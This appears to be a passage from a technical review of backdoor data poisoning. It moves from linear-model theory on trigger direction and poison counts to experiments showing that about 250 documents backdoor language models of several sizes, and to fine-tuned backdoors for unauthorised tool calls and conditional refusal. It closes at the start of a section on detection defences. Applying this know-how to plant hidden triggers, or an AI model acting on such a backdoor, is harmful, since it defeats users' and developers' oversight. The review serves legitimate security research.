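Suppose all clean inputs have a value of exactly zero along some direction u of length 1, as when one pixel is black in every training image. An attacker adds a single example, ru, with the label +1. We can split the weights into a part v at right angles to u and a part su. By Pythagoras, ‖w‖² equals ‖v‖² + s². Clean scores depend only on v, and the poison's score is sr, so the loss separates into the ordinary clean loss, which involves only v, and

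½s² + C max(0, 1 − sr).

While the poison's score is below 1, this second expression falls as s rises, until s reaches Cr. If r is greater than 1/√C, the poison's score reaches 1 before s reaches Cr, and training settles at s = 1/r. The paper's condition for a single poison to implant the backdoor is therefore r > 1/√C. A shorter poison still has a partial effect. At half the threshold length, its score ends up at 0.25 instead of 1.

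The clean part v minimises the same loss as before, so every clean input keeps the score it would have had without the poison. Peinemann and colleagues prove this for linear regression too. They checked it by adding a coordinate that was always zero to real datasets. On 100 test inputs, the clean and poisoned models' predictions matched to two decimal places. The value along u has to be zero, not just constant. A pixel that was white in every image would add a constant to every score, so a poison that changed its weight would also shift the clean scores.

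At test time, adding tu to any input raises its score by ts. With C = 1 and a poison of length 2, s is 0.5, so a trigger of length 4 adds 2 to every score. If no clean score is below −2, the classifier assigns every triggered input to class +1. An unused direction is also a simple case of memorisation capacity, since the classifier can label points along it either way without changing its answers on clean inputs.

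The number of clean examples seems to have dropped out, but C hides it. The loss here adds up the examples, whereas the influence formula used an average with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖². The two agree if C = 1/(λN), which turns the threshold 1/√C into √(λN). With λ = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, the poison would have to be about 22 long. A poison of length 1 would leave s at only 0.002, which is the limit that regularisation also sets on the effect of relabelling one example of that length. So in an unused direction the clean data offer no resistance, but the penalty on large weights still does. With k identical poisons, the condition becomes

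(k/N) r² ≥ λ.

A low poison rate can therefore be enough if the regularisation is weak or the poisons are long.

### When clean data do use the direction

An attacker may not know of any unused direction. Peinemann and colleagues therefore also consider one chosen at random. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given input. Let τ be a bound on the cosine of the angle between the poison and every clean example, and let R be the length of the longest clean example. A single poison then suffices if

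r > ½ (NτR + √(N²τ²R² + 4/C)).

The proof compares the poison's pull on the weights with that of the clean examples. While the poison's score is below 1, its pull is proportional to r², and the clean examples together can pull the other way with at most NτRr. For 50,000 examples, R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the formula requires the poison to be about 5,000 times as long as any clean example. A τ of 0.1 is realistic for CIFAR-10, because a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of its images has a cosine below 0.1 with all 50,000 images more than 99.8% of the time.

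The bound is very pessimistic because it assumes every clean example pulls against the poison as hard as its angle allows. Under the hinge loss, examples with margins above 1 don't pull at all, and the others pull in both directions. If 50,000 examples of length 1 pulled with random signs, the typical total would be about 4 rather than 5,000.

Much shorter poisons also worked in experiments. Peinemann and colleagues used seven datasets, including CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into vehicles and animals, and averaged each result over ten random splits. In the classification tasks, a single poisoned example made linear models and ReLU networks give every triggered test input the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10, and on datasets of spam emails and voice recordings, the poison was no longer than the longest clean example. The trigger was also within that length on the spam data, but on CIFAR-10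 it was about four times as long as the longest clean example. Accuracy on clean inputs fell modestly in some cases. The linear models used C = 1, which corresponds to a λ of 0.00002 for 50,000 examples, so the regularisation was very weak.

Earlier proofs for a single poisoned example assumed that the attacker knew the whole clean dataset or its exact distribution. Here the attacker needs only rough facts, such as the size of the dataset, a bound on the length of inputs and the regularisation setting. The paper explicitly does not study the "undetectability or stealthiness" of the attack. A defender could find a poisoned example 5,000 times longer than the rest of the data just by checking lengths. Such an example couldn't be an ordinary image file, since pixel values have a maximum.

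The extension to ReLU networks, whose layers replace negative values with zero, needs stronger assumptions. It assumes that the network has no constant terms, that its layers are very wide, and that training moves its weights only slightly from their random starting values. Inside such a network, directions that clean data doesn't use also become less separate from those it does. By the paper's formula, two inputs at right angles have a cosine of about 0.32 after one wide random layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Clean examples therefore regain some influence over the poison, and the poison has to be longer for the proof to hold.

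The proof also relies on a trigger strong enough to overwhelm the original image. The network has no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. If the trigger is a large enough multiple of the poison, the original image becomes a small disturbance, and the network responds almost as it would to the poison alone. This proves that one example can implant a backdoor, but it doesn't explain why a faint pattern works on a recognisable photograph.

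### How the risk depends on rate, length and direction

Wang, Xian and colleagues study a more general question in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. They fix a trigger, add it to a random share π of the examples and give all of these the target label. They then bound the trained model's risk (its average error relative to the best possible predictions) separately for clean and triggered inputs.

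If we measure error as the absolute difference between two probabilities, their upper bounds become

clean risk ≤ (q + h) / (1 − π),

triggered risk ≤ (q + h) / π.

Here q is the model's risk on new data drawn from the same poisoned mixture, so it measures how well the model has learned that mixture. The probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction, is h. The bounds also require the trigger to be long enough relative to the distance between the class means in that direction.

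Dividing by π makes the second bound weak at low poison rates. Triggered inputs make up only a small part of the mixture, so a model can get all of them wrong and still have a low average error. If q is 0.001 and h is zero, the triggered risk is at most 0.005 at a poison rate of 20%. At 0.01%, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because an error in a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee a triggered risk below 0.1 at that rate, q would have to be below 0.00001.

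The trigger's direction affects h. The table lists h and its contribution to the bound on triggered risk, for bell-shaped clean data and a trigger of length 8.

| Standard deviation of clean data along the trigger | h | h/π at a poison rate of 20% | h/π at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.23 | 455 |
| 0.5 | 0.00006 | 0.0003 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Halving the spread from 0.5 to 0.25 makes h negligible even at the lower rate. For bell-shaped data, the best direction for a trigger of given length is therefore the one with the smallest variance, where the clean density falls fastest. A trigger in that direction moves inputs to where there are hardly any clean examples, so the model can learn the false label there without losing accuracy elsewhere. The paper's lower bounds support this: where many clean inputs of another class remain near the triggered ones, no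 model can do well on both clean and triggered inputs. But a good direction removes only h, leaving the term q/π, which depends on how accurately the training method fits a very rare kind of example.

Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the dataset grows, the poisoned model's risk on clean and triggered inputs stays within a constant factor of a clean model's ordinary risk. For bell-shaped data and a fixed poison rate, the trigger's length must grow like √(ln N), because a clean model's risk keeps shrinking and h has to shrink with it. Going from a thousand examples to a million raises the required length by only about 41%. If clean data have no spread at all in some direction, a trigger of any length along it succeeds. Peinemann and colleagues object that the constant can be arbitrarily large, so an attack can count as successful even when there is no useful limit on its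 risk on triggered inputs.

The results on trigger direction assume that the poison rate stays fixed as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attack can succeed when the rate shrinks towards zero, and they conjecture that the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm. A poison rate of five images in 50,000 is much closer to that open case than to the one they solve.

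The image experiments support the theory only loosely. On CIFAR-10, raising the brightness of a square patch from 15 to 30, on a scale of 0 to 255, increased the success rate from 87% to 99%. This fits the result on length but doesn't test direction. The paper also compares four attacks. Three with less conspicuous or more adaptable triggers made relatively large changes to low-variance dimensions, whereas the BadNets patch did not. This comparison is weak evidence because BadNets is also very effective, and because measuring one dimension at a time can miss a low-variance direction. For example, if two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, the direction in which one brightens while the other darkens has a variance of only 0.05.

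### A formula for the strength of the imprint

Flynn and Granziol (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, developed a theory of backdoors in linear regression for data that vary equally in all directions, so it can't be used to find which direction is best for a trigger. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues let the variance differ between directions and the number of input dimensions grow with the number of examples, which is closer to image data.

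They study two bell-shaped classes and a regularised linear classifier. The attacker takes a share π of the training set from one class, adds a pattern of length r to each of these examples and changes their labels. The important quantity is the *trigger alignment*, the amount by which a trigger of length 1 raises the score for the target class. In the paper's simplest case, the loss is squared error, and the trigger is at right angles to the line between the class means. The covariance matrix records how the clean data vary together, and both of these directions are eigenvectors of it, so clean inputs vary along them independently. If examples also far outnumber dimensions, the formula reduces to

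alignment = πQr / (A(λ + σ²) + πPr²).

Here σ² is the variance of clean data along the trigger. A, P and Q are positive numbers that don't depend on σ² or r, and A and P are almost equal when the poison rate is low.

Low variance makes the denominator smaller, so the alignment rises. More generally, Flynn and colleagues prove for squared error that the best direction for a trigger of given length is the eigenvector with the smallest variance, provided the trigger doesn't point along the line between the classes. This result depends on how length is measured. Rescaling the data so that every direction had the same variance would leave no best direction by this measure, although the images would contain the same information.

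The table shows how much low variance helps at a low poison rate. It gives the length a test-time trigger needs to bring the average input from the other class to a score of zero. In this example, each class mean is at a distance of 1 from the origin, the variance along the line between the means is 1, and the pattern in the training data has length 1.

| Variance along the trigger | 5% poison, λ = 0.01 | 0.01% poison, λ = 0.01 | 0.01% poison, λ = 0.0001 |
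|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 3,355 | 3,333 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 366 | 334 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 67 | 34 |
| 0 | 0.39 | 34 | 0.67 |

At a 5% poison rate, a direction in which clean data has a variance of 0.01 suits a trigger nearly as well as an empty one. At 0.01%, the same direction needs a trigger at least 34 times as long as the distance from the origin to a class mean. A short trigger works at this rate only if the direction is practically empty and the regularisation is very weak. In general, πr² must be at least roughly λ + σ², where π is the poison rate, r is the trigger's length, λ is the regularisation strength and σ² is the variance of clean data in that direction. When σ² is zero, this is the condition for k identical poisons in an unused direction, although the two results use different losses.

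The alignment peaks near r² = (λ + σ²)/π. It grows with r at first, then falls once πPr² dominates the denominator, because a small weight is enough to give a very long poison the label the attacker chose. In the table cell with the value 34, for instance, increasing the training pattern's length from 1 to 10 reduces the required length of the test trigger to 6.6, but increasing it further to 100 brings the requirement back to 34. The one-poison example behaves the same way, since its weight s is Cr up to the threshold and 1/r beyond it. This is consistent with the proofs that use enormous poisons, because there the attacker lengthens the test trigger as well.

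Flynn and colleagues prove that the alignment also peaks at a finite length for logistic regression and similar losses. Clean accuracy tends to rise with the strength of the training pattern. Poisons that are easy to separate from the rest of the data interfere less with learning the clean task. Adding more poison raises the alignment when the training pattern is weak, but can lower it when the pattern is already strong.

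They then tested these predictions on a ResNet-18 trained to separate airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, using about 9,600 training images. They repeated each experiment on 25 random splits. With a 2 × 2 pixel patch as the trigger, the attack's success peaked at an intermediate training strength, as the theory predicts. They also tried 20 eigenvectors of the pixel covariance as triggers, all of the same length, and the attack worked best along those with low variance.

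This is the most direct evidence that the direction matters in a deep network, but it comes from a poison rate of 5%, or about 480 images, which is nearly a hundred times as many as five. The triggers may also differ in relevant ways other than variance. In natural images, the low-variance directions tend to be fine patterns and the high-variance ones broad changes in brightness, and a convolutional network may find fine patterns easier to detect for reasons unrelated to their variance. Repeating the test on artificial images, in which the experimenter controls the variance of each pattern, would separate these two effects.

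### How five examples can outvote the rest

The low-variance explanation clearly answers the five-image puzzle in one simple case. Suppose the dataset of 50,000 examples with class means at ±3 has a second coordinate that is unrelated to the class and has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Logistic regression trained on this clean data without regularisation gives an input at (−3, 1) a score of −18, far from the boundary. If five examples are added there and labelled as the right-hand class, each has a loss of about 18 under the clean model, for a total of about 90.

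If the model gives the second coordinate a weight of 20, the score at (−3, 1) rises to +2 and the combined loss of the five poisons falls to about 0.6. The clean scores change by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, which raises their combined loss by only about 1 and the expected number of clean errors among the 50,000 examples by less than one. The weight affects the clean examples too little for them to outweigh the five poisons.

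If the second coordinate had a standard deviation of 1, the same weight would misclassify about 19% of the clean data. Regularisation would also prevent the attack. With λ = 0.01, a weight of 20 would add 100,000 to the total loss, far more than the 90 it could remove.

Deep networks may avoid this last limit if their early layers learn to amplify the trigger. This amplification, which the linear theories don't cover, may explain why some triggers work at very low poison rates while others with the same length and variance fail.

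### When the two explanations agree

The boundary and low-variance explanations both rely on directions in which the training loss curves very little. In logistic regression, the loss curves less in every direction when few examples lie near the decision boundary, and less along a single direction when clean inputs vary little along it.

Having few clean examples near the boundary can lower the curvature along a direction about as much as having little variance in that direction. With class means at ±3 and an unrelated second coordinate of variance 1, the curvature along that coordinate is about 0.0010. With class means at ±1, which put more examples near the boundary, and a variance of 0.01, it is about 0.0011. An influence function would estimate nearly the same shift along that coordinate from a given poisoned example in both datasets. A large estimated shift is therefore not evidence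 that a lack of examples near the boundary is the cause.

Under both explanations, clean accuracy should hardly change, and both apply when a trigger moves inputs into an empty gap between classes. Feng and colleagues' results at 0.01% fit either explanation, since their compact cluster of triggered features could also lie far from all clean data. The paper is inconsistent about where the cluster should be. One stated objective is to pull the poisoned samples towards the centre of the target class, but the loss used in the attack only draws triggered features together and has no term for the boundary.

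The explanations lead to different predictions for a trigger that moves inputs parallel to the boundary. If a trigger's strength depends on how close the triggered inputs are to the boundary, this one should be weak, because the clean model still classifies those inputs with large margins. Those margins hardly matter if strength depends instead on how little clean data varies in the trigger's direction.

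Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment that bears on this, although they designed it for a different purpose. They drew 100 examples from two classes with means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), a variance of 3 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second, and poisoned 20% of them. The learner predicted each label from a weighted average of nearby examples. They varied the trigger's length and angle and repeated each setting 20 times. Error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger ran parallel to the boundary. Another setting used a trigger of length 3 towards the target class, which moved the other class's average input exactly to the midpoint, where it would be under the boundary explanation.

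That is evidence against nearness to the boundary alone as the explanation, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The boundary explanation requires a nearly empty gap between the classes, and here the classes overlap. Clean data are about 3,600 times as dense at the midpoint as at (−3, 3), where the parallel trigger of the same length moves that average input. The result may therefore show only that triggers work better where clean data are rare.

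### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would keep the clean density equal at the two places. In the dataset with means at ±3 and an unrelated second coordinate of variance 1, clean data are exactly as dense at (−3, 2.76) as at the midpoint, (0, 0). An experimenter could place the same number of poisons at each point, in equally tight clusters, and send the triggered test inputs to those points. The attack at the midpoint should need fewer poisons if nearness to the boundary matters, and about the same number if only density matters. The experimenter could then reduce the variance of the second coordinate in steps without moving either cluster. If the low-variance explanation is right, the attack at (−3, 2.76) should need fewer poisons at each step, although its distance from the boundary stays the same.

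The comparison would have to subtract the success rate of an unpoisoned model. Inputs at the midpoint fall into the target class about half the time even without poisoning, so a raw success rate would overstate the boundary's effect. The test should also cover both a linear model and a network that learns its own features, because a network can change the variance along a trigger during training.

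For real images, researchers could take many triggers of equal length and, before any poisoning, use a clean network to measure the margins of the triggered images and the variance of clean features along the direction in which each trigger moves them. They could then train networks from scratch with five poisons per trigger, using several random starts, and see which measurement better predicts success. Feng and colleagues report neither measurement for their triggers. Flynn and colleagues report the variance of pixels rather than features, and don't report the margins.

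## Whether the number of poisons or their share decides

To tell whether the number of poisons or their share matters, researchers have to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the poisons fixed. Results on CIFAR-10 alone can't settle the question because the training set is always the same size. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, poisoning a model trained on a thousand times as much text takes a thousand times as many poisoned documents, but if it needs only a fixed number, a larger dataset offers no protection and gives the attacker more places to put them.

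Results from simple models are mixed. The number of poisons needed grows with N for a regularised classifier that averages its loss, but not for a support vector machine that must fit every example.

### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study a learner that fits every training example exactly. They ask how freely its class of models can label inputs that never occur naturally. The class can memorise m separate sets of such inputs if, for every way of giving each set one of two labels, it contains a model that assigns those labels and still agrees with the true classifier on clean data with probability 1. The *memorisation capacity* is the largest m for which such sets exist.

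Suppose the second coordinate in the two-sign picture is exactly zero for every ordinary sign, the first coordinate of a stop sign is between 1 and 2, and a sticker adds 4 to the second coordinate. A linear classifier with weights (1, 0) labels every stop sign with a sticker "stop". One with weights (1, −0.75) scores the same signs between −2 and −1, so it labels them all "speed limit". The two classifiers agree on every ordinary sign, so the stickered stop signs can take either label and the capacity is at least 1. In general, if clean data occupy only s of d dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s.

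If the second coordinate of ordinary signs varies a little, so that they fill a thin rectangle around the origin, any tilt of the boundary misclassifies a wedge of them and the capacity drops to zero. More flexible models can have spare capacity even when clean data cover the whole input space. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true label changes once. A learner that allows five label changes can then reverse the label at two isolated points, using two changes for each. Clean data land on a single point with probability zero, so the capacity is at least 2.

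Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity, counting only sets that the attacker's triggers can reach, is at least 1. A capacity of m allows m different triggers at once. If the capacity is zero, no attack meets their definition of success.

That definition is strict because it requires that the errors on clean and triggered inputs can both shrink towards zero. In the earlier logistic regression with a faint second coordinate, clean data fill a thin region, so the capacity is zero once the tails of the bell curves are trimmed. Yet five poisons implanted a backdoor there with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Zero capacity rules out a perfect backdoor, but an imperfect one can be enough for an attacker.

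### Why clean data drop out of the count

Suppose a model fails to give the attacker's label to more than 10% of triggered inputs. It has at most a 0.9⁵⁰ chance, or about 0.5%, of fitting 50 randomly drawn poisons. With five poisons, the chance could be as high as 59%. So if there are enough poisons to rule out every model that hasn't learned the backdoor, a learner that fits them all has probably learned it.

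How many is enough depends on how varied the models are. The usual measure is the VC dimension, V, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the attacker tolerates a failure rate of ε on triggered inputs and a probability δ of an unlucky draw, a sufficient number of poisons is of the order of

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of poisons needed does not depend on the number of clean examples. More clean data leaves the learner fewer models to choose from, but every remaining model still fits all the poisons. The attacker can therefore keep the number of poisons fixed as the training set grows, even though the poison rate falls towards zero.

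This count is constant only with respect to N. A linear classifier in 1,000 dimensions has a V of about 1,000, so a 10% failure rate requires about 10,000 poisons, a fifth of CIFAR-10. A network that can fit any labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images has a V of at least 50,000, for which the formula gives about 500,000 poisons, ten times the size of the dataset. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how five images can be enough. It covers the worst model that fits the data, whereas a real training method picks a particular one. The proofs for linear models need only a single poison because they use this fact. V also rises with model size, so the theorem doesn't predict a constant count when developers enlarge the model along with the dataset.

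The result also depends on the learner fitting all its training data. The logistic regression with the faint second coordinate shows what can happen when it doesn't. Its poisons sit at (−3, 1), and the clean data's resistance to a large second weight grows in proportion to N. The table gives the smallest number of poisons that moves that point across the boundary when the model is trained without regularisation.

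| Clean examples | Fewest poisons | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.002% |
| 500,000 | 2 | 0.0004% |
| 5 million | 19 | 0.0004% |
| 50 million | 188 | 0.0004% |

As long as the clean data barely weaken the backdoor, one or two poisons are enough, and the number needed looks constant. Beyond about half a million examples, the backdoor's success depends on the poisons' share of the data. Researchers who test a limited range of dataset sizes could easily mistake the initial flat stretch for a true constant. Backdoors in models that match pictures with captions may have shown both patterns, since 75 poisons became less effective only in the largest training sets.

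### 250 documents at four model sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested dilution on a much larger scale by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for making the best use of a computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination with three random seeds.

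The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next. They compared the perplexity of each model's output after 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as visibly damaged text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

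A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the following shares for the standard amounts of data.

| Model | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (worked) | 500 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% | 0.0070% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% | 0.0021% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00030% | 0.00060% |
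| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% | 0.00032% |

Poisoning 0.0014% of the training data was too little to implant a backdoor in the smallest model, while about a ninth of that share was enough in the largest. A single threshold share for all models can't explain these results.

The experiment tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so "near-constant" is a rough description of the number needed. The threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. It could have doubled undetected from the smallest model to the largest, but it can't have grown 22-fold, as the training data did. The learning curves provide finer evidence. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes acquired the backdoor after seeing a similar number of them, although they had by then seen very different amounts of clean text.

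### Other backdoors, batches and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also resumed the pretraining of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% over 300 training steps, and the attack's success tracked the number of poisons the model had seen. The amount of earlier clean training made little difference. Versions of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches all learned the backdoor from about four fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate.

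A batch is the group of examples that training averages over before each update to the weights. When poisons filled a larger part of each poisoned batch, the model needed to see more of them to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates that contain poison. That would make sense, because common training methods rescale each update, so ten poisons in one batch don't move the weights ten times as far as one. The researchers leave this question for future work. The effect should matter little for an outside attacker, whose few documents would rarely land in the same batch.

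Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data much more widely in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed, using datasets of between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. This hundredfold change barely changed how many poisons the attack needed. For the backdoor that makes GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisons for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Fifty poisons are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

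They then searched for formulas that fit these results. The one for Llama, with k poisons among n examples, is

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k).

By this formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisons among 1,000 examples and 34 among 100,000. The required count grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of n, so slowly that the growth would be hard to notice. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have led to a different equation. The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo is certainly rough, since it puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 poisons, well below the number needed in the actual runs.

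The number of poisons needed also depends on how the victim trains the model. For GPT-3.5-turbo, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised that number from 20 to 90. The attack on Llama generally worked best when the poisons were spread evenly through the training data.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. Pythia's all started near 100% success and faded slowly over at least 1,700 additional steps, but the speed depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as many steps as the one before. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's training, the backdoor almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. An attacker whose documents come early in training may therefore need more of them.

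### Why more clean data may not help

These experiments measured how an attack's success depends on the number of poisons. They did not establish why clean data fail to dilute the poison, and the explanations below are partly conjecture.

The number of poisons may matter more than their share partly because of how language models are trained. The limit of 1/N in the influence formula applies to a model that has reached the minimum of its average loss. A language model usually passes through its pretraining data about once, and each document contributes to one update. The size of that contribution depends on the learning rate and the batch size, not on how many other documents the dataset contains, so k poisons make k such contributions whatever N is. Clean data can weaken the backdoor only if their own updates undo these changes. Souly and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly,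 though the effect of the learning rate fits it.

Training on clean data does little to remove a backdoor if its trigger is rare. When the trigger phrase never occurs in ordinary text, the clean data contains no examples of normal writing following it, so nothing contradicts the poison. In a language model, such a phrase plays the same role as a direction that clean inputs don't use. The backdoor still decays slowly, because clean text changes weights that it shares with other tasks.

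Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analyse a model in which each training example carries information about just one coordinate, chosen at random. With 50,000 examples and 50 coordinates, each coordinate gets about 1,000 clean examples, so a single poisoned example is 0.1% of the evidence about its coordinate. With 50,000 coordinates, each gets one clean example on average and more than a third get none, so a single poisoned example can decide the outcome for its coordinate. In that case, the poison rate determines how many coordinates are affected, but not how badly. A rare trigger resembles a coordinate with no clean examples, although the theory concerns damage to ordinary predictions, not backdoors.

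Larger models may also learn more from each poison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), an early study of fine-tuning attacks, reports a misclassification rate more than twice as high for a model with 3 billion parameters as for one with 770 million. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a reliable backdoor needed 23 poisons at 1.5 billion parameters and 15 or fewer at 7 billion. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) finds the same tendency across several model families, though Google's Gemma-2 probably shows the opposite.

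In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, model size and clean data grew together, so a larger model's faster learning could have hidden some of the effect of diluting the poison. Additional runs at 600 million and 2 billion parameters partly separate the two by varying the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. Success remained similar. The fine-tuning results are stronger evidence, because the model stayed the same while the data grew a hundredfold.

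### More complicated behaviour

Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result doesn't show that the same number could teach a frontier model a complex policy, such as leaking data through its tools. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether harder behaviours need more poisoned documents.

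In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to make an additional, unauthorised tool call when a certain cue appeared in its instructions. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, but successful installation was common from about 1,000.

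The number of poisons mattered again, but this took roughly ten times as many as GPT-3.5-turbo needed to switch languages. The models and training methods also differ, so the difference in behaviour may not explain the whole gap. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weak test of dilution. Chance played a large part near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

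The share did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisons didn't outnumber clean examples, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor made the unauthorised call on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisons outnumbered clean examples, only 7 of 27 did. The model apparently learns the behaviour from the poisons and learns from the clean examples when not to use it. This doesn't constrain an attacker at very low poison rates, because clean examples are then plentiful.

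### Preferences without a trigger

If rare triggers succeed because no other training text contradicts them, poison about an ordinary subject should be easier to dilute. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on web text to which they had added a tiny amount of text, with no trigger, that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements favouring that company.

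They set the poison at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so one can calculate the amount of poison from the model's size and compare models trained on similar amounts at very different shares. The figures show the rise, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size.

| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Smaller model, higher share | Larger model, a tenth of the share |
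|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01%: +9.5 | 709 million, 0.001%: +11.1 |
| 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001%: +11.2 |
| 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01%: +18.7 |

In three of the four rows, a tenfold difference in share hardly changes the effect. In the second row, the effect weakens somewhat as the share falls. At a constant share of 0.001%, the effect rose from +3.0 in the smallest model to +11.2 in the largest, which saw 20 times as much poison. The amount of poison therefore predicts the effect better than its share does, even without a rare trigger. However, the larger models may again have learned more from each example, which could explain part of the rise. The tests also used the same question-and-answer format as the poison, so the format may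 have worked somewhat like a trigger.

Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect. At the highest share of poisoned data, the largest model's preference fell from +19.0 to +2.6 points, and the smallest model's fell from +18.6 to +7.4.

### When the share does matter

Damage to a model's general performance depends on the poison rate. Halder and colleagues trained language models on randomly corrupted text and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text is roughly proportional to a power of the rate. They also prove that if the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum, the damage should normally grow with the square of the rate, as in the single-neuron model of Seddik and Seddik. Their experiments gave other exponents, which they attribute to rare examples and weakly constrained directions. In one version of their solvable model, cutting the rate tenfold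 reduces the damage tenfold when clean data are ample on every coordinate, but only about threefold when clean data are sparse.

The share can also decide whether a model learns specific facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 million parameters on a mix of web text and invented biographies of 320,000 people. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the model could recall almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Recall began to rise only once their share exceeded 30%. With a 410-million-parameter model and four times as many biographies, recall jumped from near zero to 80% as the share increased from 30% to 40%.

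Gu, Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. A model reduces its loss most by using that capacity for whatever lowers the loss most per unit. If biographies are too small a share of the data, storing web text always lowers the loss more, and repeating the biographies for longer doesn't change that. This differs from memorisation capacity, which concerns whether some model in the class could fit the additional labels, not whether training would lead it to store them. The threshold share of biographies falls as models grow. Keeping only some of the biographies also helped, because each remaining one then appeared more often.

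A backdoor that consists of one short rule takes up little storage, which would explain why a model can learn it but fail to learn 320,000 biographies. If a backdoor required the model to learn a lot of new information, its poisons might need to make up a minimum share of the training data. Souly and colleagues used simple behaviours, and Pallakonda and colleagues varied the clean data too little to reveal such a threshold. A direct test would be to teach increasingly complex backdoors to a model of fixed size, holding the number of poisons constant while increasing the clean data a hundredfold or more.

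## What detection and repair methods assume, and where they fail

An attack that needs only a few poisoned examples leaves defenders little to look for. They can search the training data, examine the finished model or screen inputs while the model is in use, but in each case they must assume something about how poisoned examples or triggered inputs differ from ordinary ones. Most published tests used hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples, so their results may not apply to attacks that use only five.

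### Poisons that stand apart in feature space

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume that a network with a backdoor computes noticeably different features for the poisons than for the clean images in the same class, because training amplifies whatever helps to predict the label and the trigger predicts it very well. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and, for each class, finds the direction in which the features vary most. Each image's score is its squared distance from the class average along that direction. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the maximum number of poisons expected, and trains a new network on the rest.

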